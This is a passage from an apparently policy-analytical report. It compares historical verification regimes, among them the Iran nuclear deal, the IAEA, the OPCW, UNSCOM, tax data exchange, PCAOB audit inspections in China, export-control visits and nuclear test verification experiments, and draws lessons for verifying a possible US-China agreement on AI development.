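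To visit a suspected secret site, the IAEA had to give Iran its reasons in writing, and Iran could propose another way to resolve the concerns. If the two had not agreed within 14 days of the request, a commission of the parties had 7 days to decide by at least five votes out of eight, and Iran then had 3 days to comply. A 24-day delay matters less for uranium than for AI. In 2003 inspectors found enriched uranium particles in a workshop that Iran had renovated while denying them access. A state could finish most of a month-long AI training run in 24 days and wipe the disks in an afternoon.

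### Snapback, and where matters stand

Normally a government that wants UN sanctions has to win a vote in the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto the proposal. Under the deal, a veto could instead bring sanctions back. A party that believed Iran was seriously in breach could complain to the commission and, after up to 35 days, notify the Council. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

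Iran had no comparable recourse. The deal only records Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying. After President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept to its commitments at first (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Iran then abandoned them in stages. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

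France, Germany and Britain started the snapback on 28 August 2025. Only four states voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the United Nations record, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran responded by suspending an arrangement for new inspections that it had signed on 9 September. Snapback had worked as its designers intended, but it left the inspectors with less access. Iran, Russia and China also dispute its legal effect. In a joint letter quoted in Iran Daily's *Iran, Russia, China reaffirm end of UN Resolution 2231*, they say that the underlying resolution expired on 18 October 2025.

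The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June. American officials said the memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Days later they said Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back (Agence France-Presse, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026). But the 60 days for negotiating a final agreement ran out on 17 August without one. In early December, Iran's position was that the United States must either meet seven demands or take confidence-building measures first, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

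Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that in the latest quarter they visited only the Bushehr power station. The IAEA should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but it has not verified Iran's 440.9 kilograms of near-weapons-grade material for almost a year and a half. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran refuses to discuss inspections under threat of attack and worries that its information will leak, citing an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. In June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. A state that expects an attack has an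 obvious reason to keep a site's location secret, though disclosure may have added little to the danger in this case because Iran's enemies had their own intelligence.

### Argentina and Brazil look inside each other's plants

In the early 1980s Argentina and Brazil each had a secret uranium enrichment programme, and both rejected the NPT as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, after privately telling Brazil's president. In July 1987 President Raúl Alfonsín showed the plant to his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney. Sarney told Alfonsín before Brazil announced its own enrichment programme that September, and hosted him at the Brazilian navy's centrifuge centre at Aramar the following April.

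No treaty required these visits, and none was conditional on another. They resembled the small unilateral steps that Osgood recommended. Each government had shown its rival something it had hidden from the world. The presidential tours proved little about how much uranium a plant had enriched, but technical visits followed. In 1991 the two countries banned nuclear explosives and created a joint agency, ABACC, to account for all their nuclear material. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. The IAEA joined through a four-way agreement that took effect in 1994.

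The main argument about leakage came in 2004, when Brazil was preparing to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende. Brazil had put panels around the centrifuges and said they protected its technology. The IAEA wanted to see more, and some outside experts suspected that the panels hid a design copied from a European company. The two sides compromised: the centrifuges stayed covered, but inspectors got a better view of the surrounding pipes and valves.

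Inspectors can check an enrichment plant without seeing the machines, because all the uranium that goes in must come out. Suppose the operator feeds in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, of which 0.711% is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The product is 120 kilograms at 4%. The feed contained 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235 and the product contains 4.8, so the other 880 kilograms should contain 2.31 kilograms, or 0.26%. If inspectors measure 0.20%, about half a kilogram of uranium-235 is missing. The method fails if the operator feeds in undeclared uranium, which is why the pipes mattered. Monitors could similarly measure the electricity and data entering and leaving a hall of AI chips, but computation has no such exact balance between inputs and outputs.

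ABACC scores well on truth and leakage, and its regular inspections suit a plant that would need time to make bomb material. But its circumstances were unusually favorable. Argentina and Brazil had recently returned to civilian rule, neither had nuclear weapons, and neither seriously expected the other to attack. Even so, it took eight years from Argentina's announcement to create the joint agency.

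### What the IAEA may see and keep

Under the IAEA's standard agreement with NPT members that have no nuclear weapons, a state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, attach seals and install cameras. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. The agency checks material more often the faster a state could turn it into a bomb. It usually checks plutonium and highly enriched uranium monthly, and natural uranium yearly. An AI inspectorate could base its intervals on the length of the shortest forbidden training run.

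The agency may ask only for the information it needs, and a state can refuse particular inspectors. The state can also keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors may read them but not take them away. The same rule would suit AI usage logs, because B could read them without storing them.

Before 1991 the agency mostly checked what states had declared, and Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The agency's members responded in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which 144 countries had in force by the end of 2025. It lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually on 24 hours' notice. In exchange, the host can insist on managed access, which lets it cover or withhold sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question.

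Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a state's disclosures do not depend on what its rivals do. The treaty's five nuclear-armed members choose which of their civilian plants to offer for inspection, while the other members must declare everything. Confidentiality is also weaker once the International Atomic Energy Agency reports to its members. The Associated Press saw November's confidential report on Iran the day the agency circulated it.

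### Chemical weapons: access for everyone, challenges by no one

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 puts all its 193 members under the same rules. Each declares its weapons and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check the declarations and watch the destruction of stocks. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared.

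The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules for managed access than nuclear inspections do. A host can remove papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. It can restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed substances, and it can have inspectors pick a random sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way. The OPCW also classifies the information it receives into three levels of secrecy and gives staff only what they need for their work. These rules helped persuade the chemical industry to accept inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a verification scheme for biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information.

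Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The host gets 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse, and the organisation's 41-member council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after landing before they enter the site, but they can watch its exits in the meantime. American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the convention does not allow.

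No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't use such rights when a great power protects the suspect. Syria, which Russia protected, joined the convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. Other members relied instead on special investigations and on a team that questioned Syria about gaps in its declaration. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW was reportedly looking at more than 100 suspected sites, compared with the 27 his government had declared.

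An accuser has further reasons to hold back. It may have to reveal what its spies know, it invites demands to inspect its own sites, and the suspect looks innocent if inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings from AI monitoring equipment should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This would remove the diplomatic obstacle, but false alarms would become a problem. If each of 300 data centres set off a false alarm once every three years, inspectors would make 100 needless visits a year, each risking a leak of sensitive information.

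### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had few staff of its own. Governments lent it experts and paid their salaries, and the United States flew U-2 spy planes for it.

In 1996 UNSCOM teams began carrying radio scanners to overhear Iraqi guards, because Iraq kept moving evidence before inspectors arrived. American, British and Israeli specialists helped interpret the recordings. The guards also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could help his enemies as well as the inspectors. In 1998 the United States took over the listening, and the American inspector Scott Ritter later complained that UNSCOM received little of what the Americans collected.

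The Washington Post and the Boston Globe revealed the eavesdropping in January 1999. In March the Post reported that American technicians who installed the relay stations for UNSCOM's remote cameras had hidden equipment in them to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM's leaders. American officials maintained that the intelligence effort had served the search for weapons, which was at least partly true. But Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and many governments had dismissed this as an excuse.

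UNSCOM had already withdrawn from Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed targets that included Saddam's security forces. Iraq had no UN weapons inspections until November 2002, when a successor body staffed by UN employees arrived.

UNSCOM was good at establishing the truth. It oversaw the destruction of more chemical weapons than the war had destroyed, and in 1995 it forced Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme. But it failed badly to prevent leaks, and as a result the Council lost nearly four years of timely evidence. Iraq's reward for disclosure was also doubtful. The Council had promised to end its ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq disarmed, but in 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that disarmament would be enough.

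An AI inspectorate could also easily become dependent on one side. Most people who understand large training runs work for the companies under inspection or their competitors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If one side lent the experts and built the sensors, the other would have good reason to suspect that the equipment was also secretly collecting intelligence.

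### What 33 treaties chose

The same three researchers looked for patterns in a database of arms agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The database covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the mechanisms by whether the parties inspect each other, create a new organisation or borrow the inspectors of an existing one.

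In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time and institutions inspect them 4.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for institutions in multilateral treaties. Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. All ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and similar national equipment are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment.

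The percentages are consistent with 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, so the comparison of remote monitoring probably rests on about 21 institutional cases. Several mechanisms can come from one treaty, so they are not fully independent. The work came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and the published account gives little detail on how the mechanisms were coded. The work counts what treaties permit, so a challenge inspection that nobody has requested may count as much as daily visits to an enrichment plant.

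Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, relying mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backstop. For a treaty between only the United States and China, the same figures suggest that each country should inspect the other. Precedent is a weak reason to choose this arrangement, because the bilateral treaties mostly concerned missiles and bases that satellites could also watch. ABACC, run by Argentina and Brazil, shows that two rivals can operate a joint agency if each supplies half the inspectors, and neither country had to trust a body that the other controlled.

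## The record of tax, audit and export-control regulators

The United States and China have no treaty that lets them inspect each other's weapons. But American inspectors have read Chinese audit papers in Hong Kong, American officials visit Chinese buyers of sensitive exports, and more than 100 tax authorities exchange data on foreigners' bank accounts every year. These civil schemes cover less sensitive information than an AI agreement would. Some of their rules settle who discloses first more neatly than arms treaties do, but several exist only because one side could shut the other out of its markets.

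### Two countries list each other

A government that taxes its residents on foreign income needs to know about their accounts abroad. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up the Common Reporting Standard with the G20 countries in 2014. Under this standard, banks, insurers and investment firms report foreigners' accounts to the local tax authority, which passes the records to the account holder's home country. Each record contains the holder's name, address and tax number, the account number and balance, and the year's income from the account.

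Two countries that have signed the *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information* begin exchanging information only after they complete the following steps.

1. Each joins an older convention on mutual help in tax matters and passes laws that make its banks collect the data.
2. Each notifies a secretariat at the OECD that its laws are in place, explains how it will encrypt and protect the data, and attaches a completed questionnaire on confidentiality.
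3. Each gives the secretariat a list of the countries with which it intends to exchange.
4. The agreement takes effect between the two once both have filed these notices, each has listed the other, and the convention is in force for both.
5. Each then sends its records within nine months of the end of the calendar year.

If A lists B in March 2027 and B lists A in June 2028, the agreement takes effect between them only in June 2028, so A reveals no account data by listing B first. Any signatory can ask the secretariat for the others' lists, so A can find out whether B has listed it. The OECD also publishes the matched pairs in a table called *Automatic Exchange of Information*.

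An AI agreement could apply the same rule to each category of information. A and B would each tell a secretariat whether they were willing to exchange chip counts, run sizes or test results, and they would exchange a category only once both had named it. Making an offer would then carry no risk, but delivering the information still would.

The tax scheme also makes reciprocity a condition of the overall relationship rather than of each delivery. If A sends its records in September and B sends none, B keeps what it has received, but A can suspend the exchange immediately by written notice. The agreement allows suspension if B provides late or inadequate data, breaches confidentiality, or exempts banks or accounts in a way that defeats the purpose of the standard. A therefore risks about one year's records at a time, much as in the formal models of small repeated swaps.

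A record of interest paid in January 2025 may arrive as late as the end of September 2026. That is soon enough for tax collection but would be too slow for verifying an AI agreement.

### A security review before the first file

A country must also show that it can protect the data before others send it any. The Global Forum, an international body based at the OECD, assesses each country's safeguards before the country receives records and again afterwards. According to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025), a country with serious weaknesses must correct them before it can start or continue receiving records.

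A country that fails the confidentiality review may still have to send its own records. TicinoNews' *La Svizzera ha scambiato dati finanziari con 113 Stati* (2026) reports that Switzerland exchanged data on about four million accounts with 113 states in 2026. The exchange was reciprocal with 86 of them. The other 27 sent records to Switzerland and received none, 14 because they did not yet meet the confidentiality requirements and 13 by choice. A state with no income tax, for example, has little use for the data. An earlier notice, the Swiss Federal Tax Administration's *Exchange of information with 101 countries on around 3.4 million financial accounts*, also counted 27 countries that sent data without receiving any, 14 of them because of confidentiality. New countries have probably replaced some of the old ones, but the review evidently does keep some countries from receiving data.

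In July 2019 a hacker gave news media a large amount of data from Bulgaria's tax agency, including records that other countries had sent. Tax Notes reports that an official called this the first breach of data exchanged under the standard. According to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019), the Global Forum immediately suspended exchanges involving Bulgaria and sent security experts there. International Adviser's *Switzerland stops information exchange with Bulgaria* reports that Switzerland withheld the records it was due to send that September until the Global Forum had approved Bulgaria's repairs. The suspension protected records that had not yet been sent, but it could not recover the leaked data.

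Countries sometimes choose to stop exchanging data. Curaçao sent data to 78 partners in 2024, then suspended its exchanges in 2025 while it reviewed its safeguards.

An AI agreement would need more than the tax review, which covers whether a government can keep hackers out and will use the records only for agreed purposes. A would most fear that B's government would study A's disclosures to catch up, which it could do without any breach of computer security. The review would also require each side to show the other, or a common inspectorate, how it protects secret files.

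### Wide participation, weak checks on completeness

The OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025) reports that 116 countries and territories had begun exchanging account data by December 2025, covering 171 million accounts worth almost €13 trillion. China sent data to 52 partners in 2018 and to 81 in 2025. The United States has never joined, so the two leading AI powers do not exchange records under the standard. Russia had 69 partners in 2021, but the OECD's table has no later data for it, and Switzerland again exchanged nothing with it in 2026. Political conflict can therefore stop even a routine exchange of data about private bank accounts.

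Governments found it easier to send records on time than to check that they were complete. The OECD's *Peer reviews of the effectiveness of implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) covers initial reviews of 108 countries and territories, most of which the Global Forum finished in 2022. It rated 68 as on track, 19 as partially compliant and 21 as non-compliant. The non-compliant ones generally sent their files every year, but their most common failing was that they had done little to check whether banks reported every account accurately. Some have improved since, and a second round of reviews is under way.

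The standard does provide one useful check, because the bank reports on the customer and the home country compares the report with the customer's tax return. A customer who hides an account therefore needs the bank to hide it too. An AI agreement could similarly require cloud companies and chip suppliers to report what their customers bought. This would work less well for a secret government project, because the state could order its suppliers not to report its purchases. The tax standard exempts government accounts.

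The exchange benefits developing countries more than financial centres. Developing countries sent records covering €440 billion in 2024 and received records covering €2.7 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026), which means financial centres gave away far more than they received. Many centres had built their business on secrecy and had little to gain from equal treatment. They joined after the G20 threatened sanctions against tax havens in 2009, and the European Union later blacklisted countries that refused to exchange. Reciprocity made the scheme orderly and acceptable, but many of the countries whose data mattered most joined because of pressure.

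### The American version

Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which the United States passed in 2010, a foreign bank that did not report its American customers would lose 30% of certain payments from the United States, such as interest and dividends. Few international banks could afford that, but reporting directly to the US government would have broken privacy laws in many countries. More than 100 governments therefore reached one of three main types of agreement with the United States.

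| Agreement | Who reports on American customers | What the United States sends back |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1A | Banks report to their own government, which informs Washington | Some data on accounts that the partner's residents hold in the United States |
| Model 1B | The same | Nothing automatically |
| Model 2 | Banks report to Washington directly | Nothing automatically |

Even Model 1A is unequal. France reports the balance of an American's French account to Washington, but for a French resident's account in New York, the United States reports the interest and certain other American income, not the balance. If a company controlled by the French resident holds the New York account, France does not learn who the owner is.

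In these agreements, the United States acknowledges the need for equivalent levels of exchange and promises to support laws that would achieve them. More than a decade later, Congress has not passed such laws. China and the United States agreed on the substance of a Model 1 agreement in 2014 but had not signed it ten years later. A promise of future reciprocity is worth little once the stronger side has what it wants, so B should be wary of any AI agreement in which it opens its sites now and A promises to open its own after changing its laws.

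### The fight over Chinese audit papers

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Inspectors examine work papers, the records of how an auditor tested a company's accounts. Hundreds of Chinese companies sold shares in New York, but China blocked the board's access to their auditors' papers, citing sovereignty and state secrets. The two sides agreed in 2013 on how to request documents for investigations, and a trial inspection followed in 2017, but the dispute continued. Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations* summarises the board's finding that it had never fully inspected a firm based in mainland China.

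In April 2020 the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee, then listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the act, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board determines whether a foreign government is preventing full inspections of auditors. Companies that use the affected auditors must make extra disclosures, and if the obstruction lasts two consecutive years, the SEC, the American securities regulator, must ban trading in their shares. The limit was three years until Congress shortened it in December 2022.

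The board made its first such finding about mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. On 26 August 2022 it signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The governments have not published the text, so outsiders know its terms only from each side's announcements.

TMTPost reported that the board chose which firms to inspect on its own, read complete work papers, kept what it needed, and interviewed anyone who had worked on the audits. The Chinese regulator stressed that the board would obtain papers through the Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Both descriptions may be accurate, and the protocol allowed US officials to say they had full access while Chinese officials could say that foreigners were not acting alone on Chinese territory.

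Auditors brought the papers to Hong Kong, where more than 30 American staff worked for about nine weeks from September to November 2022. They examined eight audits by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC in Hong Kong. For some sensitive items, such as personal data, they could read the complete document but not take a copy, which is similar to the IAEA's rule for especially sensitive design documents. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet*, in a parallel inquiry the board gave the Chinese regulator a list of witnesses in August and finished taking their testimony on 11 November.

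China also reduced the material available to the inspectors. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-controlled companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited low trading volumes and administrative costs, but leaving also meant that the board could not inspect their future audits. In 2023 China dropped a rule that its own regulators had to lead on-site inspections, but companies still needed official approval before giving an auditor any document containing state secrets. China could therefore control what went into the audit files, although the inspectors could see everything in them.

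### What the inspectors found, and whether access lasted

The board published its first inspection reports on mainland and Hong Kong firms in May 2023. It found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it inspected and in three of the four PwC audits. A deficiency means the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, which does not prove the company's accounts were false. Inspectors tend to choose risky audits, so seven out of eight is a poor estimate of the failure rate across China. But the findings are good evidence that inspectors saw more than material prepared for their visit.

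The PCAOB's *All International Updates* lists fines totaling $7.9 million on three Chinese firms and four people in November 2023. Most of the money came from PwC firms whose staff had shared answers to internal training tests. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that the board permanently barred a Hong Kong firm in July 2025 over its work for Luckin and two other companies. In December 2025 the board also punished an American firm for failures that included poor supervision of an unregistered firm in China. That case points to a gap in the scheme, because auditors can pass work to firms that the board doesn't routinely inspect.

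American officials now doubt how complete the access is. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators in February 2026 that new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) quotes him asking whether there was "robust access by competent auditors". He did not announce that China had broken the agreement, and inspections had by then led to published findings and penalties. It is easier to confirm that inspectors have access to a list of files than to confirm that the contents are honest.

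The threat of exclusion clearly mattered. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* quotes Erica Williams, who then chaired the board, as saying that access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had an interest in praising the law, but the timing supports her. China had resisted for well over a decade, then agreed within two years of the law's passage. Beijing described the protocol as reciprocal because Chinese regulators could also inspect American firms, but that right was worth little, since hardly any American companies list their shares in China.

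The law also made the threat believable. Expelling Chinese companies would have hurt American exchanges and investors, so China might have expected officials to back down. But once the board had reported obstruction for the required number of years, the SEC had to impose the ban. The threat remained after the first inspections. In a statement that Caproasia reprinted, Williams said the board could consider a new finding at any time if China obstructed its work.

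### Deadlines for visiting Chinese buyers

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports with military uses. Its officials sometimes visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it exists and that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. In China, these visits follow a 2004 understanding between the US and Chinese commerce ministries. BIS sends its request to the Chinese ministry, which arranges the visit and sends its own officials along.

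The ministry could delay a visit for months without refusing it. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2022), effective from 7 October, a company could face restrictions because of a foreign government's sustained lack of cooperation. A policy memorandum issued that day added two deadlines, described in Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022).

1. If a host government has prevented a check for 60 days after the request, BIS starts to put the company on the Unverified List. Its suppliers then face extra paperwork and can no longer use certain exemptions from licensing.
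2. If the check has still not taken place after another 60 days, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence for the American goods that BIS specifies, and BIS often refuses one.

The same day, BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List and removed nine others. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022) reports that the additions included Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading maker of memory chips. For organisations that were already listed before then, the second clock started immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so it ran out in early December.

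The visits then went ahead. In mid-December BIS removed 27 organisations from the Unverified List after checking them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*. It removed another 27 Chinese organisations in August 2023, shortly before the American commerce secretary visited Beijing. The threat very probably sped up the checks, since the first group came off the list so soon after the deadline.

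Russia responded differently. In December 2022, BIS moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because it could not check them. Russia was already under severe sanctions for invading Ukraine and had lost most of the trade that BIS was threatening to cut off, so the threat had little force.

Cooperation did not guarantee a Chinese company good treatment either. BIS put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022 because the company might pass American technology to Huawei and Hikvision, which were both restricted. If A wants to offer market access in return for inspections, it should keep that bargain separate from its other complaints about B. Otherwise, B will see little point in allowing them.

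An AI agreement could use end-use visits to match the serial numbers on chips with sales records. A visit shows where a chip is on that day, but not what it has been computing or where it will be next month. The two deadlines, which total 120 days, would also be too long. The arrangement is not reciprocal either, because American officials check goods in China under American law, while the United States offers no matching visits to its own AI laboratories.

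### Reporting subsidies to everyone

Article 25 of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) subsidies agreement requires members to report the amount, purpose and duration of each subsidy that favours particular companies or industries. A government that doesn't report can still read the others' reports, and roughly half the members have failed to report in some recent rounds, even though a report does not count as an admission that the subsidy is illegal.

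A WTO member that fails to report can still read everyone else's notifications, and the others cannot withhold theirs in response. Reporting also takes work and may help a rival prepare a complaint. In 2017 the United States proposed penalties, such as barring members that report late from chairing WTO bodies, but the members did not adopt them.

The agreement offers one remedy, counter-notification. If a member believes that another has left out a subsidy, it can ask about the subsidy and, if the other member does not report it promptly, describe it to the responsible committee itself. In October 2011 the United States did this for almost 200 Chinese programmes. China did not report subsidies by its local governments until 2016, 15 years after it joined, so if embarrassment helped, it worked slowly.

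Counter-notification can also lead to disputes over method. In 2018 the United States used a similar rule on farm support to claim that India's aid exceeded 60% of the value of production for wheat and 70% for rice, against a limit of 10%. India had reported support within the limit. Much of the gap arose because the United States counted all the grain that was eligible for a guaranteed price, while India counted only what the government had bought. A and B could disagree in the same way about how to count computation.

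Counter-notification is possible because public laws, budgets and company accounts reveal many subsidies. For AI, a state could similarly list data centres that satellites had found but its rival had not declared.

### Where market pressure stops

A country will open its files to keep access to a market only if losing access would hurt it more than opening the files. China let inspectors read the auditors' papers for most of its companies listed in New York, while several of its large state companies delisted. Those companies also had commercial reasons to leave, so their departure doesn't prove that secrecy was the deciding factor, but a state with valuable secrets would have good reason to give up market access rather than open its files.

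Article XXI of the WTO's basic treaty lets members withhold information if they consider that disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. Most governments would want a similar clause in an AI agreement. If each could invoke it on its own judgement, they could withhold information about many of the training runs that most worried the other side.

The United States and China can now also put market pressure on each other. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on its lists. In October China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. In November each government got the other to suspend its measure for a year, but neither gained an inspection.

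The United States could instead offer something China wants, such as advanced AI chips, in return for regular checks on how China used them. It could send the chips in small batches and stop if China refused a visit, as the powers planned to do with reactor fuel for Iran. But every batch would strengthen China, and the offer would lose value as China made better chips of its own. The bargain might give the United States information about the chips it supplied, but China would have little reason to reveal computers it had built without American help.

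## Joint trials of arms-control inspection methods

In a joint trial, rivals or partners test an inspection method together before anyone's security depends on it. A trial commits a government to much less than a treaty does, so the United States and the Soviet Union could hold one even while Washington was accusing Moscow of cheating.

### Two explosions, measured by both sides

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries said they were observing it, but it remained unratified until 1990. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that one difficulty was measuring the yield of Soviet tests from abroad. American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning 95% of the readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

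Geology caused part of the error. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates the size of explosions in cooler rock. The formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. In 1977 the US Air Force's reviewers accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. The US government then accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations through most of the 1980s. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that favoured a full test ban, but Congress's technology office also found no technical basis for the charge.

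The Soviet Union could have removed much of the doubt by revealing the true yields of a few past tests. The treaty provided for an exchange of this data, but only after ratification, and some senators were reluctant to ratify while Soviet yields were so uncertain. The two countries finally exchanged the data in June 1988. To avoid this problem, A and B should exchange whatever they need to calibrate their instruments before an agreement takes effect.

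President Ronald Reagan wanted to replace seismology with an American method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The method needs close access, because an error of one metre in this distance can change the result by about 50 kilotons. A cable this close might also pick up signals that reveal something about the bomb's design. The trial's papers at the National Archives include an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device", presumably meant to block such signals.

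In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an American test on 17 August 1988, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, for a Soviet test on 14 September. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, the distant seismic stations that American officials considered unreliable measured it at 140 kilotons. Both results were within the expected error. For the Soviet test, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone.

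The White House said on the day of the second explosion that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988). The US government then refused to release the Soviet test's yield, although a Soviet deputy foreign minister reportedly said Moscow had no objection.

The trial led the two countries to agree on new inspection rules. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force that December. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main benefit was getting to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Van der Vink and Paine are more critical, because CORRTEX works only if the host announces the explosion and allows drilling beside it, so it cannot detect a secret test. A former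 Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that opponents of a full test ban saw this as an advantage, because trials of CORRTEX used up time. A and B should therefore ask whether a proposed trial addresses the violation they fear most.

### Practising on earthquakes

A full test ban needed a network that could detect unannounced explosions anywhere. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design one. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, describes how the group divided data into two levels. Every station would routinely send Level I data, a short summary of each signal's arrival time, strength and frequency. Stations would send Level II data, mainly the much larger full recordings, only when someone asked about a particular event. This was staged disclosure, though limited bandwidth seems to have been as much the reason as secrecy, since stations sent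 their first summaries by telex.

The group held three worldwide tests.

| Test | What the participants exchanged | Who analysed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Summaries, mostly over the world weather service's network | Experimental data centres |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings, over faster links | Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995 to 2000 | Data from a prototype of the permanent network | One prototype centre |

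Because there were centres in both Moscow and Arlington, neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis. Chinese experts also took part in the group's work, according to a United Nations record. The last test ended on 20 February 2000, when the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna took over. North and Stead report that the prototype had by then collected data from more than 200 facilities.

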